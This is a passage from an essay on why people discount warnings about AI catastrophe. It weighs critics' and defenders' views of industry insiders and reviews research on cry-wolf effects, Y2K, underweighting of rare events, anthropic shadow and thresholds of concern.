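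In a later article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years, while people outside it have had few resources to respond. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, the linguist Emily Bender says that those who predict doom and those who predict utopia agree that the technology is immensely powerful and inevitable. She thinks the public should question that premise.

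Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, worries about what exaggerated warnings do to other warnings. Ioan Marc Jones is no defender of the technology. He thinks there are serious risks that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. His complaint is that a constant supply of frightening round numbers dilutes those risks, until he can't tell whether a new catastrophe is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning one.)

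### Three replies, tested

The blogger Scott Alexander argues against the marketing theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He rejects three motives that people attribute to AI companies that warn about AI: making the product sound clever, distracting from present harms such as plagiarism, and winning regulations that shut out smaller rivals. His evidence includes people who gave up money to speak out, executives who were worried before they had companies, and experts who have never worked for an AI company.

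Giving up money is a good test of honesty because someone who is only pretending to believe a warning has less reason to do it. Suppose an employee would resign and lose a fortune with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. Most people in his position would stay either way, but his resignation is five times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise a listener's belief in the danger from 5% to about 21%.

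Coxon's sacrifice is less clear than it first appeared. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Mills that he had nothing more to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owned OpenAI shares, which might also rise if talk of extinction does excite AI investors. He also gained an enormous audience, and influence is an interest too. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, notes that Coxon hopes to keep explaining AI's future to the public. Daniel Kokotajlo is a clearer example. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million. Bender's co-author Alex Hanna told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that includes human extinction, works at OpenAI. That author is Kokotajlo, who had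 already left, so her example makes one of the least interested sources available look like an interested one.

Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up nothing so obvious by writing his post. But he said publicly that his employer had no plan for the problem he was in charge of, so the post seems unlikely to have been an advertisement.

A single resignation is also weak evidence, because the public hears about the person who left and not about the thousands who stayed. If each of a company's 5,000 employees has a one in a thousand chance of quitting in public alarm even when nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. Alexander says there are dozens of such resignations, which is harder to explain as chance, though it would help to know how many employees never saw a reason to leave.

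And sacrifice proves only that someone is sincere. People have given up everything they owned for prophecies that failed.

Alexander's second reply is that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, can't have invented the worry to sell Anthropic shares, because he voiced it years before he founded the company. In a recorded debate in October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and he did not work in technology. By 2017 he was describing his fear that companies would race one another and neglect safety.

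This shows that the fear is not a recent invention, but it doesn't show that the people giving the warnings now are disinterested. The fear is part of the reason the companies exist. Jacobin points out that it helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015, on the argument that careful people should build the technology before careless ones did. Someone who has staked a career on that argument has a strong motive to keep believing in the danger and in their own ability to manage it.

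Ben Goertzel raises the same problem about Coxon. Goertzel has long tried to build general AI, so he has a stake in the other direction. He found that Coxon had links to the effective altruism movement before joining either company. The movement tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. Goertzel reports that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that funds such work, though he calls the exact figure online gossip. If the account is right, it counts against both the theory that Coxon was doing Anthropic's marketing and the popular story that he was a neutral programmer horrified by what he saw on the inside. He would have arrived already worried, so his worry when he left is weaker evidence than a change of mind would have been.

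The third reply is the most convincing. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. A plan to raise Anthropic's share price is unlikely to explain these answers, since most of the respondents don't work there. Other biases are possible, because academics may like grants and attention, and worried researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey.

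Alexander is less careful with individual names. He lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, among experts who were not affiliated with a major AI company, though he says in the same paragraph that Hinton quit Google in 2023. Hinton fits better among those who gave something up. Alexander also mentions Yann LeCun, an equally eminent researcher who is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. A listener who discounts frightening statements from people with money in AI ought to discount LeCun's reassurance too.

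None of the three replies answers Ball's objection. Independent academics don't necessarily know how a machine smarter than people would behave, and building such systems is a different skill from forecasting their effects on the world. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, suggests a sensible distinction. Coxon is a good witness to what people at the leading companies think, because he worked at two of them, and Hubinger's post corroborates him. But Coxon has no special knowledge of how a war between humans and machines would go. On that view, Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan deserves more weight than his 10% estimate, because he would know if there were one.

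### A long record of wrong predictions

The obvious way to judge forecasters is by earlier predictions, and many of those about AI were bad. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton thought hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and those that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to attract interest but too distant for anyone to test the prediction soon.

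Bender told KQED that people have used the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money since it was coined in 1955, first research funding, then military funding and now investment. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observes that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, two of the loudest voices warning of an AI apocalypse, were also known for promises that came to nothing. Musk had been saying for more than a decade that people would be on Mars within ten years, and Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange turned out to be a fraud.

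A listener who has heard all this has a legitimate reason to doubt the next forecast, and her doubt need not come from a fear of being duped. In the table's terms, failed forecasts suggest that the experts' ratio is closer to 1 than the experts think.

This record damages the warnings less than it seems to, though. Most of the failures were promises that AI would soon be useful. They count against warnings with early dates, since an AI that can't do a radiologist's job is unlikely to seize power, but they are weak evidence about whether a highly capable AI would be safe. The most recent errors were also underestimates. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little.

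There have been false alarms about danger as well. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a text-writing program called GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Jones is right to count such cases, but his list of failures also includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for virtual reality, which were neither warnings nor about AI. He also includes warnings that gave no date, or whose date has not arrived. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036, so it can't have failed yet.

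Jones treats "Tech Bros" as one person who keeps being wrong. Most listeners probably do something similar, since nobody has time to track every executive's record. This hurts careful researchers, who are judged by the reputation of the industry's salesmen.

### Crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises false alarms for fun so often that nobody comes when a wolf appears. Emergency planners call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people less likely to act on a later warning. Jones thinks AI insiders are having this effect now.

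Some other animals respond to unreliable warnings in a similar way. Sperber and colleagues describe experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys did not act on an alarm call from an individual that had given a series of false ones. They caution that the monkeys may not be rejecting the message as people would, and may just hear that individual's calls as noise.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in people and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned participants that they were about to get an electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them again while measuring bodily signs of fear such as heart rate. The second warning frightened them less than the first. This is good evidence that one false alarm can reduce people's fear at the next warning, but weaker evidence about what they would do, since a person can feel calmer about a storm and still go down to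 the cellar.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether people were more likely to be hurt in places with more false alarms, taking account of other differences such as each tornado's strength. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

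These effects are large and concern deaths rather than questionnaire answers. But Simmons and Sutter could not see whether the victims had heard a warning or ignored it. They inferred how people responded from the casualties, and places with many false alarms might differ in some other way that also makes tornadoes deadlier.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide, night after night, whether to pay to salt a town's roads. Participants suffered a large penalty if they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights when the temperature then stayed above freezing. Very high and very low rates of these false alarms both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference.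 Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, making people more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding.

Other researchers have looked for the effect in the field and found little. In 1996 officials told residents of the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and then, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the first false alarm was not a major reason for staying put the second time. (A storm that swerves away may also strike people as a near miss, which can have effects of its own.)

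For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual false-alarm ratio in their county. The actual ratio didn't predict whether they took shelter either. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues also found that people didn't know their local ratio, but in that survey, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

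The evidence as a whole suggests that the cry-wolf effect is real but inconsistent, and weaker than officials fear when false alarms are moderately common. It would be rash to assume that one exaggerated warning about AI discredits all later ones. But weather warnings are a poor guide to AI warnings. People learn within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right, and a resident of Alabama may hear dozens in a lifetime. There is no agreed point at which a warning of extinction counts as false, so listeners can decide it was false whenever they get tired of waiting. Weather forecasters also have little to gain from a false alarm, so the tornado studies don't show how people respond to someone they suspect of lying for his own amusement, as the boy in the fable did.

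### When preparation looks like a false alarm

Some alleged false alarms may have been dangers that people dealt with in time. The usual example is the Y2K bug. To save memory, programmers had for decades stored years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years and hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the faulty code. When the date arrived, the bug caused no widespread blackouts or plane crashes, and very little else went wrong. Among the failures that did occur, a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because its software got their ages wrong, and an American system for processing spy-satellite data failed.

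Many people concluded that computer consultants, who were certainly interested sources, had duped them. The programmers who had fixed the systems thought the quiet night showed how well the repairs had worked.

Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that Y2K was a serious threat and that, if it was, the repairs had a 90% chance of working. A quiet night was then almost as likely with a threat (90%) as without one (100%). By Bayes' rule, a quiet night should lower her estimate of the threat only from 50% to about 47%, and by even less if she thought the repairs were more likely to work.

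She learns much more from places that did not prepare. If the threat was serious, an unprepared country might have had only a 20% chance of getting through unharmed, so a quiet night there should lower her estimate of the probability that the threat was serious to about 17%. The calm in unprepared places is the best argument that Y2K was overblown. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small businesses that had done very little also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for customers elsewhere. If so, their chance of a quiet night was higher than 20%, and she should lower her estimate less. Both sides are probably partly right. Programmers found real faults in banks' and governments' main systems during tests, but some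 of the money spent on minor equipment was likely wasted.

The European Environment Agency's review of alleged false alarms also found that the label was often wrong. In a chapter of the agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics accused governments of regulating an environmental or health risk that did not exist. They judged only four to be false alarms. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. In many of the remaining cases, the risk was real. In others, scientists had not settled the question or no government had acted on the alarm.

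This is strong evidence that people call things false alarms too readily, though the agency favours precaution and a stricter judge might have found more than four false alarms. It does not show that false alarms are rare. Unsettled cases may still turn out to be false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner left out alarms that led to no regulation, which is probably how most mistaken warnings end. Working out what share of warnings about new technologies are genuine would require a list of all of them, including those that everyone forgot because nothing happened.

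## Why rare events that people have not seen get too little weight

People can neglect a rare danger even when nobody has tried to sell them anything. In experiments with gambles, people choose differently depending on whether they read the odds or learn them by trying the gamble, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap. People who try the gamble usually give a rare outcome less weight than people who read the odds, often because it never came up in their tries. If people learn about disasters in the same way, they may demand visible proof more because they have seen few disasters than because they are stubborn.

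### One hundred students and six gambles

For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Each student was given three of six problems, each a choice between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each option, and each click drew a random outcome from that option. They could make as many of these free practice draws as they liked before choosing a button for a final draw that counted, at 2 cents a point.

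In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, since 0.1 × 32 = 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read these figures, compared with 28% of those who clicked.

Their samples explain most of this. Across the six problems, students typically drew about seven times from each button. The chance that seven draws from this gamble all come up zero is

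0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.48.

A student who draws seven zeros is comparing a button that always loses 3 with one that has never lost anything. A student who draws the loss once in seven tries sees an average loss of 32 ÷ 7, or about 4.6, and has good reason to avoid the gamble. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than its true probability implied took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

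Across all six problems, the choices of the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students in the clicking group made a median of 15 draws per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Wishful thinking can't explain the pattern, because the clicking group neglected rare prizes too. When the better option was a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points, 64% of the readers chose it, but only 12% of the clickers did.

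### Thirty quiet years

If an event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year therefore has a 0.99^30, or 74%, chance of not happening in 30 years.

| Chance of the disaster each year | Chance of seeing none in 10 years | In 30 years | In 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
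| 5% | 60% | 21% | 3% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

If everyone faces the 1% risk separately and estimates it from their own 30 years of experience, about 74% of people will have seen nothing and will put the risk at zero. Another 22% will have seen the event once and will put the risk at 3.3%, more than three times the true risk, and the remaining few will put it higher still. The average of these estimates is correct, but the people who have seen nothing would easily win a vote.

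Many disasters strike a whole country at once, so its people have all seen the same ones. In that case there is a 74% chance that nobody in the country has seen the disaster in the last 30 years, which would leave not even a few people to argue from experience.

Professionals have larger samples, but these can still be too small to include a rare event. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, consider a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have a 50% chance of seeing at least one seizure, and 23,024 to have a 99% chance.

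Years without a disaster should lower people's estimate of the danger. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and that it can't happen at all. After 30 years without one, Bayes' rule lowers her belief in the danger from 50% to 43%. People who act as though the danger has gone draw a far stronger conclusion than those years support.

Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most exposed to Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in March 1944. To show what a resident might learn from two decades of calm, Hertwig and Wulff use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another quiet day after n quiet days at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 quiet years, that chance is above 99.9%. The same reasoning gives only about a 50% chance that the next 20 years will all be quiet, so a resident can be right to feel safe each morning and still have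 very little reason to think the volcano will stay quiet for another generation. The 50% is not a forecast for Vesuvius, because Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible daily risk as equally likely.

### What remains when the sample is fair

Later experiments have confirmed the gap but usually found it smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap was about 19 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, which resembles a decision about whether to pay for a precaution. It was about 7 points when both options were risky. When one option was safe, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer, which is worrying for catastrophic risks.

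Small samples were the largest cause. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. They mostly made reasonable choices from what they did see, but what they missed happened to include the worst outcomes. When a sample had missed an outcome, people typically chose the option with the better record 89% of the time. *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty* (2024) reanalyses more than a million of the same draws and also presents the way people search as adaptive.

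But small samples can't be the whole explanation. Wulff and colleagues selected trials in which the frequencies people had seen were within 10% of the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials to analyse.

Recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones, may explain part of what is left, because a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person saw. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found recency only where people chose when to stop drawing, so fading memory probably doesn't fully explain it. People may stop once a run of outcomes has convinced them.

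Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2024), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices...*, separate sampling error from distortion, which means giving a frequency more or less weight than it deserves after seeing it. They cite earlier analyses in which people gave too much weight to rare outcomes they had seen, and more so when they had learned about the outcomes by sampling than when they had read the odds. On this evidence, people neglect rare events mainly when they have not seen them, or have seen them too rarely.

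Tiede and colleagues then ran two experiments in which some people chose between one option they had read about and one they had sampled. The distortion no longer differed between the two options, and people did not generally favour either. People often face this kind of mixed choice with unfamiliar dangers, because they compare a threat they have read about with a way of life they know well.

The order of events also matters. In *The Experience-Experience Gap*, Rosenberg and Eldar (2025) showed people sacks of coins from several treasure chests. Some chests brought mostly gains and others mostly losses. When people saw all the sacks from one chest together, they learned fairly accurately how much the contents varied, and they tended to play safe with gains and take chances with losses. When the sacks from different chests were mixed, people learned much less about the variation and their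 choices showed the opposite pattern. Everyday experience is usually mixed too. But the experiment studied variation in outcomes and did not directly test rare disasters.

Nobody has yet found a single explanation for the rest of the gap. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) divides the candidate explanations into memory, how people represent probabilities, and how they evaluate outcomes. Part of the gap may also come from how people who read the odds think about them. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (2026), people who had been told a gamble's odds still produced a biased sample of its possible outcomes.

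### When people give small risks too much weight

One objection is that people often give too much weight to rare events. People worldwide spend about $250 billion a year on lottery tickets, according to *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025), and some insure themselves against very unlikely losses. If people exaggerate small probabilities, a warning about an improbable catastrophe should get more attention than it deserves.

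Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this tendency into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. In the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability, and for small probabilities the weight is too high. In their 1992 version the weight is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number estimated from people's choices. For losses they estimated it at 0.69. A 1% chance of a loss then gets a weight of about 4%, and a 5% chance gets about 11%.

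In the worked example from the first section, preparation cost 10 and cut the chance of losing 1,000 from 5% to 3.5%, a benefit of 15. With these weights, the fall is from 11.1% to 8.9%, so preparation feels worth about 22. A person who behaved as prospect theory describes would be keener to prepare than the plain arithmetic recommends. (This leaves out the theory's other adjustments, such as how people value losses of different sizes.)

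Strong feelings can make the exaggeration worse. In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and hardly consider how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar finding, that people were influenced more by the worst outcome, and less by its probability, when choices involved medicines' side effects than when they involved money.

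There may be a good reason for the bias toward extreme events. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that someone with little time to think should consider the most important consequences first, even if others are more probable. This makes extreme events come to mind too easily and seem more common than they are.

The objection is correct about described risks, but the experiments behind prospect theory told people the odds and gave them no reason to doubt the figures. Hertwig and Wulff set out how the weight people give to a rare danger depends on what they have to go on:

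| What people have to go on | Usual weight of a rare danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A description only | Too much | A new parent reading about a vaccine's side effects |
| Safe experience only | Too little | A doctor who has vaccinated many children without trouble |
| A recent bad experience | Too much, for a time | A young driver after a severe crash |
| A description and long safe experience | Often too little | A factory worker who has ignored noise warnings for years |
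| Neither | No clear pattern | Researchers facing the first cases of a new virus |

The effect of a bad experience can fade quickly. In the study of young drivers, rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns became less common after a severe collision. They increased again in the third month, though not to their earlier level. People also give more weight to a warning they hear before they have had any safe experience than to one they hear afterwards.

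South Korea shows both effects. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and many South Koreans learned to ignore them. But South Korea responded to COVID-19 faster and more forcefully than most countries, which many observers attribute to its frightening 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

In *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events and the contingent recency effect*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) found that people overestimated the probability of a rare event when asked to judge it, but gave it too little weight when making choices. So a poll in which people call a catastrophe fairly likely is weak evidence that they will pay to prevent it.

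### Israeli residents and foreign tourists

Israelis and foreign visitors had different experience of the terrorist attacks in Israel from September 2000 onwards. *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response* (Yechiam, Barron and Erev, 2005) compared the number of nights each group spent in Israeli hotels. In October 2000, as the violence began, the number fell by almost 60% for foreigners and about 10% for Israelis. Between that month and October 2001, it fell by a further 80% for foreigners but rose by 20% for Israelis. Attacks killed people in every month of this period, so a return to peace does not explain the rise among Israelis.

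Yechiam and colleagues suggest that Israelis went out, came home unharmed and gradually relaxed, while foreigners had only news reports to judge by. They also telephoned 152 residents of Haifa, 40% of whom said they had planned to visit restaurants less. Of that group, 42% changed their minds, after about a month on average. Only one person changed their mind in the other direction.

Other explanations are plausible. A tourist can easily pick another country, but an Israeli who is worried about cafés has to give them up or go abroad. Some Israelis went out to show solidarity. Hotels also cut their prices, although domestic bookings kept rising after the best offers ended.

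To isolate the effect of experience, the researchers ran an experiment with 78 students. The safer option cost 2 agorot (less than half a US cent), with a 0.5% chance of costing 8 instead, and the riskier one cost 1, with a 0.5% chance of costing 200 instead. The average costs were almost the same, at 2.03 and just under 2 agorot. About 40% of the students who decided in advance what a computer should play for them 100 times mostly picked the riskier option, compared with 67% of those who made the 100 choices one by one and saw each result.

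The students who chose one by one had the full odds on the screen throughout. Their first choices were similar to those of the other students, but they became less cautious and took more risks as harmless results accumulated, even though the odds were accurate and nobody disputed them. Even the four who suffered the large loss went on to choose the riskier option more often than the safer one.

The comparison also applies to how one person's reaction can change over time. Someone who first hears of a danger is in the tourist's position and may well overreact. If she then lives with it unharmed for several years, she comes to resemble the residents. The study doesn't establish which group judged the danger correctly, and residents who went back to their cafés may have been right to do so.

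### Elke Weber on climate change

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, who had also worked on the 2004 experiment, used the gap to explain why the public worried less about climate change than climate scientists did. She argues that people take precautions when they feel at risk. Statistics from experts produce this feeling less effectively than personal exposure to harm, because they appeal to slow, deliberate reasoning and often arouse no emotion.

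Climate change caused little alarm through either experience or description. In many regions, serious harm that people could recognise as a result of warming was still rare, so even farmers and fishermen had little in their own lives to alarm them. Descriptions of climate change also lacked most of what makes people dread a hazard. When researchers asked people to rate 81 hazards, people most dreaded those that they felt they could not control and that could be catastrophic, such as nuclear weapons and reactor accidents. A gradual rise in temperature seems familiar and manageable by comparison. Some scientists, by contrast, had watched the changes in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and scientists were also more used to trusting statistics.

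Weber expected the problem to correct itself eventually, because people would learn well from growing personal evidence. She worried that they might learn too late to act. In the worked example, p would rise only after r had fallen.

Later evidence suggests that people learn less reliably from experience than this. Olschewski and colleagues report that living through a flood changes how people respond to climate change only if they blame the flood on climate change. People can't tell the cause from the flood itself, so they need a description of what they have seen, which they interpret partly through their politics.

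Weber thought vivid pictures of the future might help, but she warned that alarm has drawbacks. When Argentine farmers in one study read a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, though the political risks had not changed. She also found that people who take one precaution often take no others, perhaps because the first relieves their worry. Farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, though this may be because they had less need to.

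### Where the gambles stop resembling disasters

In the laboratory model, people can sample the danger they are deciding about. A student presses the same button repeatedly, the odds stay fixed, and each result appears at once. Olschewski and colleagues point out that real consequences may take years or decades to appear, and that people often can't tell which of many actions caused them. Until the consequences appear, people experience a harmful choice the same way as a safe one.

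New technologies add a further difficulty because they change. Ten uneventful years with today's AI are a sample of how today's AI behaves. If a more capable system would carry different risks, people would learn little about them from that sample, even if it were larger.

The model fails completely for an event that would end civilisation, since nobody can experience it and then choose again. This also affects what anyone can learn from the past. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly from how often such things have happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that these records make the worst disasters look too rare, because a disaster that prevented observers from existing can't appear in any observer's history. ("Anthropic" here refers to the way our own existence limits what we can observe, and has nothing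 to do with the company.)

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Over some long period, each has a 50% chance of suffering a certain disaster, and where it strikes there is only a 10% chance that anyone will be around afterwards. At the end, 500 planets have had no disaster and 50 have had one but still have inhabitants. Of the 550 inhabited planets, only 50, or 9%, have the disaster in their past. If p is the true probability and q is the chance that there are observers afterwards, the share is

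p × q ÷ (1 − p + p × q) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 9%.

If nobody can survive a certain kind of catastrophe, no inhabited planet will have one in its past, however likely the catastrophe is. For ordinary disasters, people can make up for their own short experience by asking their grandparents or looking at other countries. That wouldn't work here, because every record they could consult comes from a planet where the catastrophe hasn't happened.

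Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) disputes this and argues that the missing histories do not bias our estimates in the way that survivors bias an ordinary sample. The disagreement is largely about whether our survival counts as evidence. Suppose an observer on one of these planets has found no trace of the disaster and thinks it equally likely that its probability was 5% or 50%. Her planet had a 95% chance of escaping in the first case and a 50% chance in the second, so she should become about 66% confident that the risk was the lower one. This ordinary calculation needs no correction for planets where nobody is left.

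The shadow appears if she takes her survival for granted and asks only what share of inhabited planets have clean records. That share is 99.5% if the risk was low and 91% if it was high. Because these figures are close, her confidence in the lower risk should rise only to about 52%.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports treating our survival as evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has an excellent reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The opposing argument is that if there are enough planets, someone was bound to survive somewhere, and those survivors would find themselves alive whatever the odds had been. Philosophers disagree about how to reason about such cases.

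If survival counts as evidence, humanity's long history is reassuring about natural disasters. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall argued from 200,000 years of human survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. But almost all of that history predates technologies that are only a few decades old. If such a technology carried a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that nobody survived, 74% of civilisations that built it would still exist after 30 years, and none of them would have seen such a disaster.

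## Small risks ignored until disaster strikes

Some people know that a danger exists and could give a fair estimate of its probability, but still do nothing to prepare for it. One explanation is that they have a threshold of concern, a probability below which they treat a risk as zero. A woman with a threshold of 1% might know that her street floods about once in 500 years and never consider flood insurance.

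She ignores the risk entirely, whereas the students who sampled gambles only gave rare losses too little weight. The difference matters when the stakes rise. In the worked example from the first section, preparation cost 10 and had a 0.3 chance of averting a loss of 1,000. Someone who treats a 5% risk as 1% sees a benefit of 3 and declines to pay, but would pay if the loss were 10,000, because the benefit would then be 30. Someone whose threshold for taking a risk seriously is above 5% sees no benefit, however large the loss. As *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* notes, people who dismiss a probability in this way also neglect the consequences. Telling them how terrible a catastrophe would be, or making protection cheaper, should therefore have little effect.

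Ignoring risks below some threshold of probability isn't unreasonable. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) argue in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not lead productive lives if they worried about every rare threat.

Under prospect theory, people may give a very small risk of disaster too much weight or too little. The theory seems to predict only the first, since it has people exaggerate small probabilities, but Kahneman and Tversky recognised that their weighting curve was not well defined near zero, as Botzen, Thepaut and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks*. Robinson and Botzen (2019), in *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk*, place complete neglect at the zero end of that curve.

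### Urns, farms and forty dollars

Paul Slovic and four colleagues reported the best-known experiments on the threshold in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) gives the details. Participants imagined drawing one ball from each of six urns. If the ball was blue, they lost points unless they had given up 1 point to insure that urn. In the first urn, one ball in 1,000 was blue and drawing it lost them 1,000 points. In the last, a quarter of the balls were blue and drawing one lost them 4. The average loss from each urn was 1 point, the same as the premium, so a cautious person should have cared most about insuring against the loss of 1,000.

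Only about 20% of the 109 participants insured against that loss, while more than 80% insured against losing 4 points. Many explained their choices in terms of a threshold. One said of the first two urns that "the chances of picking the blue ball are too small to worry about".

Slovic and his colleagues also offered an explanation that needs no threshold, which is that each extra point lost may hurt a little less than the one before. If losing 1,000 points feels only 437 times as bad as losing 1 (a typical figure in later work on prospect theory), then a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 feels about 0.44 times as bad as losing 1, so it isn't worth paying a premium of 1 to avoid it. Results from the urns can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the probability fell whenever the loss rose.

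The researchers then ran a more realistic experiment, in which 30 people each managed a simulated farm for 15 simulated years, choosing crops, fertiliser and insurance. They could insure against any of five hazards for $500 a year each. The hazards ranged from a 25% chance of losing $1,980 to a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would mean losing the farm. In the first year, people were again more willing to insure against the small, likely loss. By the last year, half of them were buying all five policies, which suggests that neglect of unlikely disasters can wear off when people face the same decision repeatedly. A second group, whose pay depended on how well their farms did, behaved similarly.

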